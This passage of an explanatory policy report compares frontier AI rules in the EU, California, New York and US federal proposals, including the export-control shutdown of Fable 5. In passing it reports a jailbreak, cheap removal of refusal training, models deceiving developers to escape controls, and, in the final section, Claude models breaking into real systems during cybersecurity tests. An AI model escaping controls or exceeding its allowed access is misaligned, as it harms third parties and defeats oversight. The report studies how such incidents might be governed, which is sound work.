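A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the developer of a new one. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this normally happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, the limit would be 2 × 10^25. This spares the many businesses that make small adjustments, but it measures danger poorly, because removing a model's refusal training takes only a tiny fraction of the original computation. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit.

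### The code of practice

The Act states these duties in a few sentences, and Europe had no technical standard that explained how to fulfil them. The Commission therefore asked independent experts to draft a code of practice, which they published in July 2025 after consulting about 1,000 companies, researchers and other participants. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

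That chapter requires a developer to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. The developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and explains which it will accept. For each new model, it then gathers evidence, decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justifies the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or the developer can't find anyone qualified.

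Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm, such as damage to someone's health.

The report resembles a safety case, but it has an important weakness in that the developer proposes its own limit on acceptable risk. This is a little like letting a bank choose its capital ratio and then explain the choice to its supervisor. There was little alternative when the code was written, because nobody had an agreed limit. The AI Office can at least compare the reports and ask one developer why it accepts a risk that another does not.

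### Enforcement and delays in Europe

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a risk and, if necessary, restrict or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

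The older product-safety method has been slower. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but the bodies writing the European standards missed their deadlines. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the dates to December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Companies can assess their own products efficiently when they have a detailed standard to follow. Without one, a maker of hiring software has to guess how accurate or unbiased its system must be, even though the software's purpose is clear.

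### Disclosure laws in California and New York

Governor Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. The law has applied since January 2026 to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, so the law covers some unreleased models.

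New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. New York put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, but the office does not have a bank supervisor's general power to judge how well a company manages its risks.

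Neither state requires approval before release. A developer that published a weak plan and followed it would probably comply with both laws. Disclosure can still help. Investors, journalists and rival companies can compare the plans, and a developer that breaks a public promise is easier to punish. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills from Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts and in international approaches.

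What a company must report depends heavily on how the law defines an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the two state laws with the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as a death or loss of property, before an event counts as a critical safety incident, whereas the federal draft did not. For example, California requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury. The state laws do cover cases where a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, which the federal draft left out.

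The federal draft also had much larger penalties. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* reports a maximum of $1 million per violation per day, while the state laws cap liability at between $1 million and $3 million. A 60-day violation could therefore have cost a developer $60 million. In exchange, the draft's most controversial part would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Mollenkamp of CQ-Roll Call.

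### The June 2026 order and the shutdown of Fable 5

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI a few days before the sponsors released that draft. According to Mollenkamp, the order set up voluntary reviews of new frontier models by federal agencies. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has a budget of $15 million, is responsible for much of the work. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls this budget too small for systematic assessment. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer's salary is $1 million a year, so the whole budget would pay for 15 engineers for a year.

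The same month, the government showed that developers could not always choose whether to follow its views. Anthropic released Fable 5 around 9 June, judging by the dates in Raschka's comparison of open and closed models. Officials then used export controls to force the company to disable the model because of the disputed jailbreak. It was still offline on 26 June, but the government later relented, and by early September Anthropic had released its successor, Fable 5.1.

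Congress wrote export-control law mainly to keep weapons and sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. The law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends a controlled item abroad or shares controlled technology with foreign citizens inside the United States. These controls don't affect domestic sales of a machine tool, but a ban on foreign access to an AI model with millions of users can amount to a complete shutdown if the developer cannot tell which users are foreign.

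The intervention was quick, which helps when a flaw might aid hackers, but it lacked a settled procedure. No published standard defined how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify intervening, and developers could not know in advance what tests a model would have to pass to come back online. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual rules for challenging an agency in court. By contrast, when the FAA suspends a company's certificate in an emergency, the company can ask the NTSB to review whether an emergency exists, and the board must decide within five days.

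Third Way calls the American arrangement "ad hoc governance" in which the White House decides on releases through executive orders and export controls. An article on Representative Ted Lieu's website, *House AI kill switch bill unveiled OpenAI hack raises alarms*, mentions clampdowns on OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. Third Way wants mandatory vetting instead, and argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The car example is wrong, because American carmakers certify their own models. The argument for a predictable procedure is stronger, because even a developer that opposes regulation might prefer known rules to a sudden order.

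The administration's practice has since moved closer to compulsory approval. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as its current approach, and reports that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's posts in September dismissing calls for AI safety rules.

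### The FRONTIER Act and private verifiers

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for frontier AI. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable political shift.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It kept the safety provisions of their June draft and dropped much of the rest. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later substantial modification. The bill would have licensed private "independent verification organizations" to examine developers. King, of the Foundation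 for American Innovation, a think tank, explains in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that these organizations would judge whether a very large developer had a framework that could adequately reduce catastrophic risk if the company followed it. King likes this design because detailed technical standards would soon go out of date if they were written into the law.

The July bill would also have created a public register of large frontier developers and shortened the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident required no harm. Another post there, *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, reports that the Commerce Secretary could have issued emergency orders to suspend or restrict a model, even one that its developer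 used only internally.

Using private verifiers is similar to requiring large companies to have their accounts audited, and the verifiers' independence would matter just as much. Under the July bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would have reported every year on whether the verifiers remained independent of the developers. Such reports would probably reveal a problem like the one at the rating agencies sooner, but would not stop it on their own.

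Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. The July text would have stopped states from passing new laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier developers, but the revised bill would not override stronger state laws. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what the verifiers consider adequate.

### The MONITOR Act and approval before release

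Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which makes it the closest of the three to aircraft certification. However, Schiff would have independent organisations evaluate the models instead of building a large government testing staff. These evaluators would come from outside the developer, whereas the FAA relies on manufacturers' employees.

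Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the administration's current practice into law, which could give developers the stable procedure that Anthropic lacked in June. The bill would not provide the missing measure of safety, so officials would still have to decide whether a jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 was serious enough to justify refusing approval.

### The SAFE AI Act and officials inside the company

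Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a draft text on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, Jacobs refers to models that "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" while the companies write their own rules. Maloy, by contrast, wants developers to show that they have "done their homework" and wants states to keep room for their own safeguards.

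According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill therefore combines a bank supervisor's presence inside the company with an aircraft regulator's power over individual products. Testing before internal deployment would also cover the months when a developer uses a model internally before selling it.

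The draft would also let CAISI require developers to limit how fast their models' abilities grow, or what goes into developing them, and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The nearest precedent in banking may be the Fed's order that stopped Wells Fargo from growing until its management improved. The Fed could check Wells Fargo's size in its accounts, but CAISI would have to choose a measure of ability and stop developers from working around it.

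Finally, developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, this is closer to the strict liability Weil wants than to ordinary negligence. The rule fits cases where an AI agent breaks into a stranger's computer without being told to, but it fits less well when a model does what a criminal asks.

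Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, although the power to issue emergency orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed it in March 2027, evaluators would probably not have their full powers until September 2028. Some delay is unavoidable, because the government would have to hire evaluators and write standards. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors of all three proposals will have to introduce them again in the next one.

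### The measures side by side

An asterisk in the last column marks an interpretation rather than a claim by the people who drafted the measure.

| Measure | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | When the check happens | Who performs it | Closest older regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Makers and users | A listed purpose, or a role in a regulated product | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Usually the maker, sometimes a testing body | EU product-safety law |
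| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models | Developers | More than 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the Commission | Before release and throughout use | Developer, usually with outside evaluators, then the AI Office | Bank supervision* |
| California SB 53 | Developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | More than 10^26 operations | Disclosure at release, incident reports afterwards | Developer | Reporting of vehicle defects* |
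| New York RAISE Act | Large developers | More than 10^26 operations | Disclosure at release, incident reports afterwards | Developer, reporting to a state office | Reporting of vehicle defects* |
| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | A new frontier model | When the developer submits the model | Federal agencies | Aircraft certification without the obligation* |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | Anthropic | A jailbreak | After release | Federal government | Grounding of an aircraft* |
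| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | More than 10^26 operations (July text) | When verifiers assess the developer's framework | Licensed private verifiers | Company auditing* |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Plans to release a model | Before release | Independent verifiers, with official approval | Aircraft certification* |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Plans to use or release a model | Before internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company | Bank supervision, with product liability* |

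The differences matter in cases like the one in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. California's law would probably not have required a report unless someone was hurt, because the models did not try to deceive anyone. An approval rule that applied only at release might have come too late, since the tests caused the break-ins. Evaluators inside the company could have checked whether the test environment was connected to the internet, but they might have missed the mistake, as Anthropic's own staff did. The companies whose systems the models entered could probably have sued Anthropic for the damage under the SAFE AI Act's liability rule, even if an official had approved the test.
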